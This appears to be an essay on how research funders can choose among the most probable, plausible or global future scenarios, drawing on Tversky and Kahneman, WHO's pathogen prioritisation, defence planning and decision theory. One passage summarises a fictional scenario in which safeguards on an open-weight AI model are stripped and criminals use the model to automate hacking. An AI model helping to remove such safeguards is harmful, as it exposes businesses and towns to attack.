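Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, named the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more likely than a bare one. In their best-known problem, they described Linda, a thirty-one-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. About 85% of the students who compared two statements about her judged "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" more probable than "Linda is a bank teller." Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first statement cannot be more probable than the second.

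Some of those students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. An experiment with professional forecasters avoided this problem by showing each person only one statement. *Conjunction Fallacy* describes the participants as 115 analysts from industry, universities and research institutes who attended a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. *Burdensome Details* reports that the second group gave systematically higher probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman found such errors among lay people and experts, including when the same person judged both statements.

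In the forecasters' defence, the invasion may have reminded the second group of a route to a diplomatic break that the first group had failed to imagine. The second group's higher estimate would then be reasonable, and the first group's would be too low. If a detailed story makes an event seem more likely to a planner, she should raise her estimate of the event itself, by any route, and keep the story's probability below that.

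Asking for numbers of cases instead of probabilities also helps. Tversky and Kahneman found that people then made the error much less often. The city's planner could ask experts to picture 100 possible versions of 2050 and estimate how many have an empty harbour, and in how many of those the insurers left first.

Imagining an event can change how likely it seems. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll reported that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election thought his victory more likely than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Tversky and Kahneman had suggested an explanation in 1973, that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of a plausible way for it to happen (quoted in Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for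 Surprises*, 2025). A team that has spent six months on one scenario can very easily think of how it would happen, so the scenario may seem more likely to them.

Style also affects how plausible a scenario seems. Eidinow and Ramirez argue that people judge a story partly by whether it "feels right", and they recommend that scenario planners learn to tell stories well so that decision-makers learn from the scenarios. This is good advice for someone presenting several scenarios with equal care, but if a funder intends to choose only the most plausible one, following it favours the team with the best writer.

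A funder can check for these effects with a design that Derbyshire and colleagues describe from earlier experiments by Schoemaker and by Kuhn and Sniezek. Before and after a scenario exercise, participants gave a forecast and a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. If a team's estimate for its own scenario rises while it is writing the scenario, the funder should ask what new evidence the team found.

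### Surprises that both criteria miss

Planners at Shell and elsewhere turned to plausibility partly to escape the limits of past experience. Derbyshire and colleagues doubt that this works, arguing that people judge plausibility by comparing a story with what they already know, much as they do when they estimate a probability. Choosing scenarios by plausibility would then exclude the same extreme events as choosing them by probability.

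They tested this on a common method, Intuitive Logics. Its users draw diagrams of the forces that affect an outcome, then name the two most extreme outcomes they still find plausible. In the experiment, 264 people with university degrees studied such diagrams for COVID-19 deaths in England and for house prices in the United Kingdom. The participants saw the current figure, £264,244 for the median house, and gave high and low values for the coming months. Some gave "probable" values, some "plausible" ones and some "surprising" ones.

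For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was roughly £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". "Surprising" also produced the widest range for COVID-19 deaths, but those answers varied so much that a few enormous estimates may account for much of the difference. The plausible range for house prices was wider than the probable one by a small but statistically significant amount, so Derbyshire and colleagues slightly overstate their finding when they conclude that people treat "plausible" and "probable" as much the same.

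They propose changing the method to ask for surprising outcomes instead of plausible ones. They want the planner to describe as many unlisted events as she can instead of leaving them in an "other" category. In the harbour district, a surprisingly high population might lead her to ask what would make people move *toward* a dangerous coast, such as a collapse in farming inland.

The experiment measured how wide people's ranges were, but not whether the extra width was useful. Its participants were mostly non-specialists who worked alone online for about twenty minutes, whereas a real exercise can bring experts together for days. Asking for surprises is still worth trying because it takes little effort. The planner will have to apply the same tests of consistency and mechanism to the answers before deriving research from them, and some will fail.

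### What an improbable story is good for

A scenario with a 5% chance of happening can still help researchers identify what they don't know. In one ending of the Centre for Future Generations' *Plateau* scenario, an American company releases a powerful open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with safeguards meant to survive further training by malicious users. A research collective removes the safeguards within months without making the model any less capable, and criminals use the modified model to automate hacking. This exact story will almost certainly not happen, but readers can ask whether such safeguards are technically possible, how to test them before a release, and how a small retailer or town council could defend itself. The answers would be useful in many futures where the details differ.

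A story can also attract people to a problem. A security researcher may see little for her to do in "AI misuse", but recognise her own field in an account of stolen passwords and crippled logistics firms. Derbyshire reports that Shell kept probabilities out of its exercises in the 1970s partly because participants lost interest in futures with low probabilities, even when those futures could do great damage. At the Johnson Space Center, the scenario the leaders had rejected still influenced what they did. According to Chermack and colleagues, discussions during and after the retreat covered working with commercial partners, and the centre later formed alliances with industry and created the post of chief technologist. This is one case, from a study whose lead researcher had spent decades at NASA, and the centre might have changed anyway as private companies became more capable.

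The Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios for diversity as well as plausibility. They differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and in whether one dominant actor or many competing ones control AI. In *Plateau*, AI remains useful but narrow, and in *Big AI* a few companies sell capable agents and gain great power over the economy. The other three are *Diplomacy*, *Arms Race* and *Take-off*. The team decided against giving each scenario a likelihood because it wanted policymakers to think about every scenario and what they could do in it.

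A funder who borrows these scenarios should also look at what the team removed. The team left out the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Someone funding research on the benefits of open models would want to restore it. The team also stopped updating the scenarios in April 2025. *Plateau* has AI progress flattening further by late 2026, so anyone using the set now should first check whether this is still plausible.

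## Choosing the most global scenario

The empty harbour story covers the insurers, banks and families of one city. If farming inland collapses, people may crowd into the harbour district however expensive insurance becomes, and a planner who described only the city would not anticipate this. She may therefore prefer the most global scenario, but she first has to decide whether it should cover the whole world or every part of life, because the two kinds take different work to build.

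### Scenarios for the whole world

A worldwide scenario covers all regions and how they affect one another. In 2010 drought and fires destroyed much of Russia's wheat, Russia banned grain exports, and Egypt, a major customer, had to look for other suppliers as prices rose. A planner needs both countries in the same scenario to see how the drought led to the price rise, because separate scenarios for Russian farming and Egyptian food could include each event without showing the connection.

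Climate researchers work with worldwide scenarios because greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, has used a set called the Representative Concentration Pathways, which assume different concentrations of these gases over time. An engineer cannot design a drain from a gas concentration, so researchers first have to work out what each pathway means for a particular place. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) mentions studies that did this for flooding and for future demand for air conditioning.

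A worldwide scenario also includes much that no single user can influence. A national funder that adopts one may pay for research that governments could use only if they all acted together, so it should record who would act on the results of each project.

### Joining partial scenarios into one

An all-encompassing scenario joins partial scenarios for technology, the economy, politics and the environment. Putting them side by side isn't enough, because specialists may make conflicting assumptions about one another's subjects. For example, an energy ministry's scenario may have farmers growing fuel crops on land where the agriculture ministry expects wheat.

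Morphological analysis is a systematic way to join them. The planner lists the factors that matter, writes several mutually exclusive hypotheses for each, forms scenarios by taking one hypothesis per factor, and discards the inconsistent combinations. The Centre for Future Generations used a simple version when it combined the answers to nine yes-or-no questions about AI.

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method in the 1940s, and it became a standard tool of the French school of foresight, *la prospective*. *Scenario Planning Evolution in Two Parallel Paths* (Ghazinoory, Golkar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this school with Shell's. Shell's planners used scenarios mainly to change how managers thought. The French school, which Gaston Berger founded in the 1950s and Michel Godet later formalised, developed around public planning and sought structured methods and a more universal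 framework.

Suppose an agricultural institute wants to plan its research for 2050 and has chosen six factors.

| Factor | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | Reliable | Frequent drought |
| Irrigation | Unlimited | Rationed |
| Crops | Today's varieties | Drought-tolerant varieties |
| Trade in food | Open | Restricted |
| Diet | As much meat as today | Much less meat |
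| Subsidies | Paid for output | Paid for environmental results |

These give 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, combinations. The French agricultural research institute INRA (now INRAE) built such scenarios in stages with a method called SYSPAHMM. Michel and Clémentine Sebillotte developed the method. Its name abbreviates the French for system, processes, clusters of hypotheses, and micro- and macro-scenarios. A team using it works roughly as follows.

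1. The team describes the system, in this case farming and whatever affects it, and the processes that are changing it.
2. It writes hypotheses about how each process could develop.
3. Experts judge which hypotheses influence which others, and the team groups the closely linked ones into clusters.
4. From each cluster, the team builds small scenarios, or micro-scenarios.
5. It combines compatible micro-scenarios into large ones, or macro-scenarios.

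Suppose the institute's experts find one cluster in rainfall, irrigation and crops, and another in trade, diet and subsidies. Each cluster has eight (2<sup>3</sup>) combinations. In the first, nobody would ration irrigation if rain were reliable, which rules out two. In the second, the experts think a government that restricts trade to secure its food supply would pay farmers for output rather than for environmental results, which also rules out two. Combining the six remaining micro-scenarios from each cluster gives 36 macro-scenarios.

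Some of the remaining combinations are still inconsistent. A government that subsidises environmental results would hardly allow unlimited irrigation during droughts. Two micro-scenarios in the first cluster include such irrigation and two in the second include such subsidies, so the team removes another four combinations, leaving 32.

Working in stages saves much more effort when there are many factors. Twelve factors with three hypotheses each produce 3<sup>12</sup>, or 531,441, combinations. If the experts sort the factors into four clusters of three, each cluster has 27 combinations, so they examine only 108. If they then keep three micro-scenarios per cluster, these form 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81, macro-scenarios. However, they discard 24 of the 27 combinations in each cluster before seeing how these would interact with the other clusters, and one that looks dull alone might have produced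 the most important macro-scenario.

Clustering the hypotheses by how they influence one another also matters. If the institute sorted them by subject, with weather in one group and politics in another, the economists and agronomists would each write their usual partial scenario, and nobody would examine the connections until the end.

All 32 of the institute's scenarios cover the same six factors and are therefore equally global. Morphological analysis ensures that a scenario is broad and consistent, but the institute needs another criterion to choose among the 32. Scenarios that differ in scope can also be impossible to rank by breadth, since one may cover more regions and another more parts of society.

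### What breadth finds and what it costs

A broad scenario is most useful when two factors together call for research that neither would call for alone. A plant breeder with only a climate scenario might spend fifteen years on drought-tolerant maize for cattle feed. If the scenario also covers diet, she may notice that people could be eating much less meat by the time the maize is ready, and work on drought-tolerant beans and lentils instead.

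Broad scenarios also give people in different fields a common reference. If flood engineers and crop scientists use the same climate pathway, a ministry can combine their findings without first reconciling two sets of assumptions. Someone can also use a public scenario instead of paying for a new one. In an example from Wheatcroft and colleagues, a British municipality uses the national energy scenarios that National Grid publishes every year to help decide whether to build a district heating scheme, which heats many buildings from a shared source.

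The borrowed scenarios may include little about the municipality's own circumstances, such as whether a large new housing estate will need heat. Wheatcroft and colleagues note that general-purpose scenarios tend to be less relevant to a particular question. Adding the housing estate makes the scenario more relevant but less probable.

Whether breadth raises or lowers a scenario's probability depends on what the planner does with the added ground. A broad scenario that is rich in detail specifies the climate *and* the diet *and* the subsidies, and all of them have to come true. A broad class of scenarios leaves those matters open, and any of its members will do. As in the problem about Linda, an added condition B can't make a scenario A more probable, but admitting an alternative C can't make it less probable:

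P(A and B) ≤ P(A) ≤ P(A or C)

Of the institute's 32 scenarios, 20 involve frequent drought. If all 32 were equally likely, which they surely aren't, each would have a probability of about 3%, and the class "frequent drought" would have a probability of about 63%. A planner who wants breadth because she is unsure what will happen should therefore choose the class. She then has to design research for it, which is difficult because a breeder can't tell from "frequent drought" whether farmers will be able to irrigate. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the American defence department both had to solve this problem when they moved from named cases toward broad classes.

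### From named diseases to families of viruses

In 2017 and 2018, WHO drew up short lists of diseases that urgently needed research, including Ebola, Lassa fever, Zika and an unknown "Pathogen X". A country that prepares for a named disease may face a different one. The United Kingdom, for example, had planned mainly for influenza when a coronavirus arrived.

WHO widened its approach in 2024 and asked for research on whole families of viruses. For WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), more than 200 scientists from over 50 countries assessed the evidence on 1,652 pathogens, covering 28 viral families and a core group of bacteria. An expert group for each family first removed pathogens with little or no potential to cause an epidemic. Its members then answered a questionnaire independently, saw the group's anonymised answers and could revise their own after discussion. They rated each remaining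 pathogen from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high risk), or said there were too few data to judge. A committee made up of the groups and outside experts settled the results in May 2024.

The main reason for the change was what WHO calls the streetlight effect, named after the story of someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. Scientists know most about pathogens that have already caused outbreaks, but the next pandemic may start with one they have hardly studied, perhaps in a poor region with many animal species and little disease surveillance.

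Vaccine developers need a specific virus to work on, so WHO divides the work into levels. Researchers do basic research and surveillance on every family, whatever its apparent risk. Within the more dangerous families, they also study *prototype pathogens*, which serve as models for developing vaccines and drugs against their relatives. They still develop separate products for *priority pathogens*, the known threats. Nipah virus is both a priority pathogen and the prototype for its family. WHO replaced the earlier entries for MERS and SARS with the two coronavirus subgenera to which those viruses belong, so that the entries also cover undiscovered relatives.

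COVID-19 offers some support for using prototypes. Researchers working on MERS had already learned to stabilise the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells, and several COVID-19 vaccines used the same technique against a virus that was unknown when the research began. But the researchers had learned it by studying one particular disease, so the episode also supports keeping specific cases within a broad programme.

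Knowledge doesn't always carry over so well. HIV is the prototype for the retroviruses, and four decades of intensive research have produced effective drugs against it but no vaccine. A funder should therefore ask, for each virus family, how similar the members are in the features that a vaccine or drug depends on.

The wider view also depends on limited evidence. WHO acknowledges that much of the information needed to assess these pathogens is missing, undocumented or hard to review systematically. It still treats the consistency of results across the expert groups as a sign that the method is valid. This is weak support, because the groups used the same questionnaire and definitions, and would all have tended to give low ratings to viruses nobody has looked for.

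The change also didn't shorten the list of priorities, which now includes seven subtypes of influenza A and five kinds of bacteria, among them those that cause plague and cholera. WHO rates eleven viral families and the bacteria as high risk. The vaccine funder CEPI strongly supports the approach, and its head, Richard Hatchett, called it "a vital shift". But a smaller funder that agrees with him might still not know which of the eleven families to fund first.

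### From planned wars to capabilities

During the Cold War, American defence planners sized their forces largely against one enemy, the Soviet Union. They had a wider range of threats to consider in the 1990s, and in 2001 the Department of Defense adopted *capabilities-based planning*. Paul Davis's 2002 monograph for the department, *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, defines this as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities that suit a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices. Davis contrasts it with building forces for a specific threat and scenario.

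He objected to the *point scenario*, which fixes the details of a war as well as the enemy. "North Korea invades South Korea" still leaves open how much warning there is, which allies help and whether the invader uses weapons of mass destruction. Such circumstances heavily affect how hard the operation is, so a force that wins one version of the war may lose another. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) likewise attributes the weakness of earlier analysis to point scenarios more than to the use of threats. Planners can still consider a war with North Korea as long as they vary its details.

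Davis starts with fifteen possible scenarios, from an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait to an American attack on drug lords in Latin America. He uses them only to stretch the planner's imagination. From them he derives seven "operational challenges", missions that a future commander might have to carry out in many different wars, such as quickly halting an invading army. Planners then break each mission into its essential components and test these in varied and difficult circumstances.

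To halt an invasion, the commander must set up command and surveillance, get forces into position, deal with the enemy's air defences and attack the advancing troops. Davis suggests stopping them within 100 kilometres, as the defence of Kuwait might require. An army that meets little resistance on the ground covers 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so the defenders have one to two and a half days. They must therefore have nearly everything ready when the war begins, unless they can slow the attacker first. A planner can measure progress by how long it takes to set up good joint command after a warning. Davis deliberately leaves open how to deal with air defences, since stealth aircraft, long-range missiles or direct attacks on the defences might all work.

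Davis's scenarios include a Russian attack on the Baltic states but not Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. His first challenge still describes that invasion well because it specifies the task but not the country. A research funder can define problems the same way. For example, "Detect an unknown respiratory virus within a week of the first cluster" is specific enough for an engineer to work on, whichever virus it turns out to be.

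Critics object that capabilities-based planning fails to set priorities. If an uncertain future is reason enough to buy something, a planner can justify almost any purchase. The politicians who pay may also want to know which war the money is for.

Davis (2007), in *Rethinking Defense Planning*, still insists that flexibility has to fit within a budget that forces choices. He also limits his list of seven challenges to those that need the attention of top leaders. The defence secretary, for example, needn't urge the Air Force to seek control of the air, because it will do so anyway. But meeting all seven challenges can still cost more than a country can afford. To choose between halting an invasion and destroying terrorist strongholds, someone has to judge how likely and how serious each need is, which brings particular enemies back into the discussion.

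Mazarr, Best and colleagues (2019) conclude in *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process* that any workable approach has to consider both threats and capabilities. Nearly two decades after the department adopted the new approach, they found that its planning still tended to narrow to single "approved solutions" and adapted slowly, for instance to changed conditions in Europe. They recommend that a small team constantly produce rough scenarios, from which leaders choose three or four for closer study. This seems a good approach for research funders too, since rough scenarios cost little and funders pay for detail only where it might change a decision.

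### Whose world a global scenario describes

A scenario can cover every country and still reflect the concerns of a few. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 world model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned of a future collapse if growth continued. Amílcar Herrera and colleagues at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina replied in 1976 with a Latin American world model, *Catastrophe or New Society?* They argued that much of humanity already lived in hunger and misery, and that the main obstacles were political and social rather than physical. They used their model to work out how each region could meet everyone's basic needs. A funder might have drawn research on resource depletion from the first world model and research on housing, food and education from the second.

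Advocates of wide participation argue that people should help write the scenarios that describe their future. Ghazinoory and colleagues report a broad shift from scenarios written by experts to ones that many groups develop together. In work on climate adaptation, such scenarios also help people with different disciplines and interests talk to one another.

WHO put some of this into practice. It chose experts primarily for their scientific knowledge but also tried to balance sexes and world regions, and the expert groups met online to make that easier. Its final committee stressed that the importance of a virus family varies between regions and welcomed separate analyses for each region. According to VaccineNation's *WHO and CEPI call for broader pandemic research approach*, each family is also to have a research consortium with "equitable participation", especially where its pathogens are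 known or likely to circulate.

Participants may still have little influence over the result. WHO staff approached the chairs and the experts, and almost all the participants were specialists, so a nurse in a district with frequent outbreaks had no obvious way to take part. Wide participation can also produce a scenario that nobody objects to but that is too general to design a project from.

It probably helps most when the planner is still listing factors, because a factor nobody lists will be missing from every combination. A tenant farmer reading the institute's six factors might ask who will own the land in 2050, since tenants have little reason to plant trees or improve soil that they may lose. Adding ownership as a seventh factor, with two hypotheses, would double the combinations from 64 to 128, and the institute would have to check the extra 64 or drop another factor.

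## Deciding between one scenario and several

The most probable, the most plausible and the most global scenario may each call for a different research programme. A planner can fund one programme or divide the money among all three. To decide, she has to estimate what each programme would achieve in every scenario on her list, including the ones it wasn't designed for.

### Expected value and leverage

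The coastal city's first calculation assumed that a programme is worthless outside its own scenario. Without that assumption, a programme's expected value is the sum, over all the scenarios, of each scenario's probability times the programme's result there:

EV = *p*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p<sub>n</sub>r<sub>n</sub>*

The result *r<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between scenario *i* with and without the research. If storms get milder, embankment research has a result near zero, because the city would have stayed dry anyway.

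Research results vary between scenarios mainly because leverage varies. Leverage is how much a given amount of research changes the outcome if a scenario occurs. It is low when other people will solve the problem anyway, when nobody can solve it, or when the findings arrive too late to use. The most probable scenario can therefore be a poor basis for a research programme if leverage is low there. Some AI safety researchers use this argument to justify preparing for advanced AI that arrives soon.

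A programme's results can be harder to estimate than the probabilities of the scenarios. A planner should estimate them for whole scenarios rather than for one factor at a time, because some effects appear only when factors combine. For example, someone may prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, but may want it sooner if AI is easy to make safe. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Hua and Belfield of how well European competition law would work as AI develops. Their factors could combine in 486 ways, so they mostly assessed the law against each factor separately, which misses such effects. The need to estimate results for whole scenarios is a good reason to keep the list of scenarios short.

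### A worked example

Suppose an AI safety funder has four scenarios and four candidate programmes, each of which would use the whole budget. Programmes 1, 2 and 3 fit scenarios A, B and C respectively, while programme 4, which is broad, does something useful in all four scenarios. All the numbers are invented.

| | A: fast AI progress, few developers | B: slow progress, many developers | C: a new technical approach | D: an international halt | Expected value | Largest regret |
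|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Probability* | *35%* | *30%* | *20%* | *15%* | | |
| Programme 1 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4.55 | 12 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4.30 | 9 |
| Programme 3 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 3.60 | 10 |
| Programme 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 7 |

For programme 1, the expected value is 0.35 × 10 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.15 × 1, or 4.55. The last column shows regret, the gap between the chosen programme's result in a given scenario and the best result any available programme would achieve in that scenario. If C occurs, a funder who chose programme 1 gets 0 but could have had 12, so the regret is 12.

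Scenario A is the most probable. Suppose experts find the story behind B the most plausible. A funder who wants the most global design basis uses all four scenarios together. Choosing by probability, plausibility or global scope then leads to programmes 1, 2 and 4 respectively. Programme 4 has the highest expected value and the smallest maximum regret, although it gives the best result only in D.

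Programme 4 would have a lower expected value than programme 1 if it achieved only 4.5 in every scenario, or if the probability of A rose above about 40%, with the other three probabilities scaled down in proportion. A funder could easily misjudge either number by that much.

The funder should be most suspicious of the row of fives. Programme 1's team can explain how it would help in a world with fast progress and few developers, and a critic can check the explanation. The advocates of a broad programme may have given it a moderate score in every scenario because they haven't worked out what it would deliver in any of them. Before accepting the fives, the funder should ask them to name one result that somebody could use in each scenario.

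Leverage can also change the ranking. If programme 3 achieved 20 in C instead of 12, its expected value would be 5.2, the highest of the four, even though C has only a one in five chance. A funder who considered only A because it was the most probable would not make this comparison.

### Choosing by regret

Someone who distrusts the probabilities can ignore them and choose the programme whose largest regret is smallest. This rule, *minimax regret*, requires only the table of results. In the example it selects the same programme as expected value, but the two rules choose differently if the broad programme is less productive. Programme 4 remains the choice under minimax regret as long as its uniform result is at least 3, but under expected value that result must be at least 4.55. A funder who expects 4 from it therefore has to decide whether avoiding a large missed opportunity is worth a lower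 average.

If the funder ignores probabilities, a very unlikely scenario can determine the choice. Programme 1's largest regret comes from C, and it would still be 12 if C had a one-in-a-thousand chance. The funder has to exclude such scenarios beforehand, which requires at least a rough judgement of probability.

Regret also depends on which programmes are on the list. Suppose programme 4 achieves 3.5 everywhere. Its largest regret is then 8.5, still the smallest of the four. If the only team that could run programme 3 disbands, the best available result in C falls from 12 to 3.5. Programme 1's largest regret then falls from 12 to 6, and programme 4's falls from 8.5 to 6.5. Under the rule, the funder should now switch from programme 4 to programme 1, although neither programme has changed. Some people consider this a decisive objection to the rule. Others reply that regret is supposed to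 depend on what someone could have had instead. In either case, a planner who uses the rule should check that every programme on the list is a real option.

### Dividing the budget

So far, the funder has had to choose a single programme. Whether dividing the money is better depends on how results grow with spending.

Suppose first that results grow in proportion to the budget, so that half the budget produces half the result. The expected total of any mixture is then a weighted average of the four expected values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Programme 4 should therefore get the whole budget, for an expected total of 5.

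Research often has diminishing returns instead, because the first grants go to the best ideas and the best people. Suppose each programme's results grow with the square root of its share of the budget, and that results from different programmes add up. A quarter of the budget then buys half of a programme's full result. If programme *k* has expected value *E<sub>k</sub>* at full funding and receives the share *s<sub>k</sub>*, the expected total is

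*E*<sub>1</sub>√*s*<sub>1</sub> + *E*<sub>2</sub>√*s*<sub>2</sub> + *E*<sub>3</sub>√*s*<sub>3</sub> + *E*<sub>4</sub>√*s*<sub>4</sub>

The division is best when the last euro adds the same amount in every programme, because moving a little money from one to another then no longer helps. An extra euro adds an amount proportional to *E<sub>k</sub>*/√*s<sub>k</sub>*, so these amounts are equal when each share is proportional to the square of the programme's expected value. The best shares are about 27%, 24%, 17% and 32%, for an expected total of about 8.8.

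This mixture achieves roughly 9.0 in A, 9.6 in B, 9.2 in C and 6.0 in D, so it does better than programme 4 alone in every scenario. The funder would therefore divide the money even if it didn't mind risk. The exact shares matter little. Giving each programme a quarter produces an expected total of about 8.7, so a committee needn't spend long deciding whether B should get 24% or 28%.

Both assumptions favour the mixture. If programmes 1 and 4 would develop the same safety test, their combined results are worth less than the sum of the two, because the second version of the test adds little. The square root implies that one per cent of the budget buys a tenth of the full result, which is hard to believe for a programme that needs a laboratory.

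A research team has a minimum viable size. It may need an experienced leader, a few people with different skills and enough computing power or equipment to run a real experiment. Below that size, it may produce reports but no usable results. The table shows the best result the funder can get if a programme achieves nothing below a certain share of the budget and its results follow the square root of its share above that threshold.

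| Smallest workable share | Best choice of programmes | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | All four | 8.8 |
| 30% | 1, 2 and 4 | 8.0 |
| 40% | 1 and 4 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 4 | 5.0 |

A second or third programme adds far more than a fourth. This is a reason to run a few properly staffed programmes rather than many thinly staffed ones, unless the work is small enough for one or two people to do.

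The calculation also assumes that nobody else funds this research. If others do, the best shares apply to everyone's combined spending. For example, if governments already spend nearly all their money for this research on programme 1, a small foundation may do best to put its whole budget into programme 3, even though that programme's scenario is improbable, because this brings the combined spending closer to the best shares.

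### Robust decision making

Calculating expected value requires a probability for each scenario, and people who have to approve a programme together may not agree on one. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the American policy research organisation RAND warn that people in a dispute will pick whichever probabilities support the policy they already want. They are also dissatisfied with the usual alternative of three or four written scenarios, because any small set misses many important futures and may neglect problems that build up slowly, since people prefer stories about a single dramatic event.

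The method they propose, *robust decision making*, uses a computer to test strategies against a very large number of futures. A strategy is robust if it performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of them. A team goes through roughly these steps:

1. It lists the strategies, the goals and the uncertain factors, and builds a computer model that connects them.
2. It runs each strategy through many different futures. Any future counts as plausible if the available information can't rule it out.
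3. It has the computer search for futures in which a promising strategy fails, and looks for what those futures have in common.
4. It revises the strategy, often by adding a rule for changing course when new information arrives, and tests it again.

The third step matters most because it reverses what planners usually do. A team that likes its strategy can easily imagine futures in which the strategy succeeds. A computer avoids this bias and can follow much longer chains of cause and effect. According to research that RAND cites, people who simulate a future in their heads rarely track more than three main variables and six steps.

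A large and varied set of futures is also more likely to contain something close to the real one. In an example from RAND, the American Press Association asked 74 commentators in 1893 to describe life in the 1990s. One correctly expected businesses to communicate by electric transmission. Another expected rising productivity to make three hours a long working day. Nobody in 1893 could have known which of them to believe, but a plan that worked in both futures wouldn't have depended on choosing correctly.

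The coastal city could use the method for its seawall. *INSTITUTIONAL DECISION-MAKING HEURISTICS*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes how planners can compare flood walls by their regret or by the chance of a flood, use what they learn to design new walls, and add futures that show how the walls differ. They repeat this until they understand the trade-offs. The final choice may be a wall that wasn't on the original list, such as a low one with foundations strong enough for a later extension.

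A committee can bring probabilities back in at the end, when only a few uncertainties still matter. RAND recommends asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. In the worked example, programme 4 has the highest expected value as long as scenario A's probability is between about 15% and 40% and the other scenarios' probabilities stay in the same proportion to one another. A committee member who gives A 20% and another who gives it 35% can therefore agree on programme 4 without settling their disagreement about AI.

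The method needs a model that calculates how each strategy performs in each future, a plausible range for every uncertain factor, and a measure of success. Engineers have such models for floods, but research funders have nothing nearly as good for how a grant leads to a discovery and how a discovery changes the world. They can still imitate the third step without a model by paying a few critics to search for scenarios in which the proposed programme would be useless.

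*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) raises two philosophical objections to robust decision making. The first is that the method's advice may seem sensible only because people tacitly assume probabilities, which the method is supposed to do without. Suppose a planner generates 100 versions of scenario C and ten each of A, B and D, and counts the futures in which each programme achieves at least 6. Programme 3 succeeds in 100 of the 130 futures and looks very robust. But the count is informative only if the 130 futures are about equally likely, and most of them are versions of C because the planner chose to generate more of those.

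Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for "good enough" instead of looking for the best option while taking robustness into account. In the example, the result depends heavily on the standard. If 3 is good enough, programme 4 is acceptable in all four scenarios and each of the others in two. If the standard is 6, programmes 1, 2 and 3 are acceptable in one scenario each, and programme 4 in none. A funder who uses this rule therefore needs a reason for the standard that is independent of the table. A seawall has a natural threshold, because it either keeps out a surge of a given height or it doesn't, but a research programme rarely has one.

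Mogensen and Thorstad look for justifications for the rule in decision theory and voting theory, and use these to choose between versions of it. For a research funder, robust decision making seems most valuable as a way to find weaknesses in programmes and improve them. This use doesn't depend on whether the final choice should be "good enough" or the best.

### Choosing a portfolio with vague probabilities

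Liesiö and Salo (2012) developed a method for planners who can say a little about the probabilities of scenarios but can't give precise figures. The method, presented in *Scenario-based portfolio selection of investment projects with incomplete probability and utility*, also allows for planners who can't say exactly how much risk they are willing to take. Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and colleagues (2017) extended this work in *Scenario-based portfolio model for building robust and proactive strategies*.

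In the version by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, participants make statements such as "B is more probable than C" or "D has at most a 10% chance". The computer considers every set of probabilities that fits these statements. It discards a portfolio, meaning a combination of projects, if some other affordable portfolio has at least as high an expected value under all of those sets and a higher one under at least one. The portfolios that remain are *non-dominated*. Projects then fall into three groups:

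- *Core* projects are in every non-dominated portfolio, so the funder should choose them.
- *Exterior* projects are in none, so the funder can drop them.
- *Borderline* projects are in some, so they are the ones worth discussing.

Suppose the AI safety funder can now afford two of the four programmes in full, the values of their results can be added together, and it trusts each probability only to within five percentage points. Within those limits, programme 2 is never worth more than 4.7 and programme 3 never more than 4.3, while programme 4 is always worth 5. Any pair without programme 4 contains programme 2 or 3, and replacing that one with programme 4 always improves the pair. This rules out three of the six possible pairs and makes programme 4 core. The other three programmes are borderline, because each is the best partner for programme 4 under some of the permitted probabilities.

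If the funder then learns that C has at most a 20% chance, programme 1 is worth more than programme 3 under all the remaining probabilities, and programme 3 becomes exterior. The funder can therefore eliminate programme 3 without settling on a single figure for C. Such information normally shortens the list and cannot turn a core project into an exterior one. Vilkkumaa and colleagues therefore advise starting with loose statements and tightening them only if the result is too vague to use.

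They tried the method in 2015 with a group of Nordic steel and engineering companies that wanted to build SmartSteel, a shared digital platform for tracking steel from its manufacture to the finished building. In four workshops, the companies' research and development leaders wrote three scenarios for 2030, listed 23 possible actions and rated each action's effect in each scenario from 0 to 100. They ranked the scenarios by probability differently, so the only general statement they adopted was that each scenario had at least a 10% chance. With that minimum, only 36 of the 390,656 ways to pick up to seven of the 23 actions were non-dominated.

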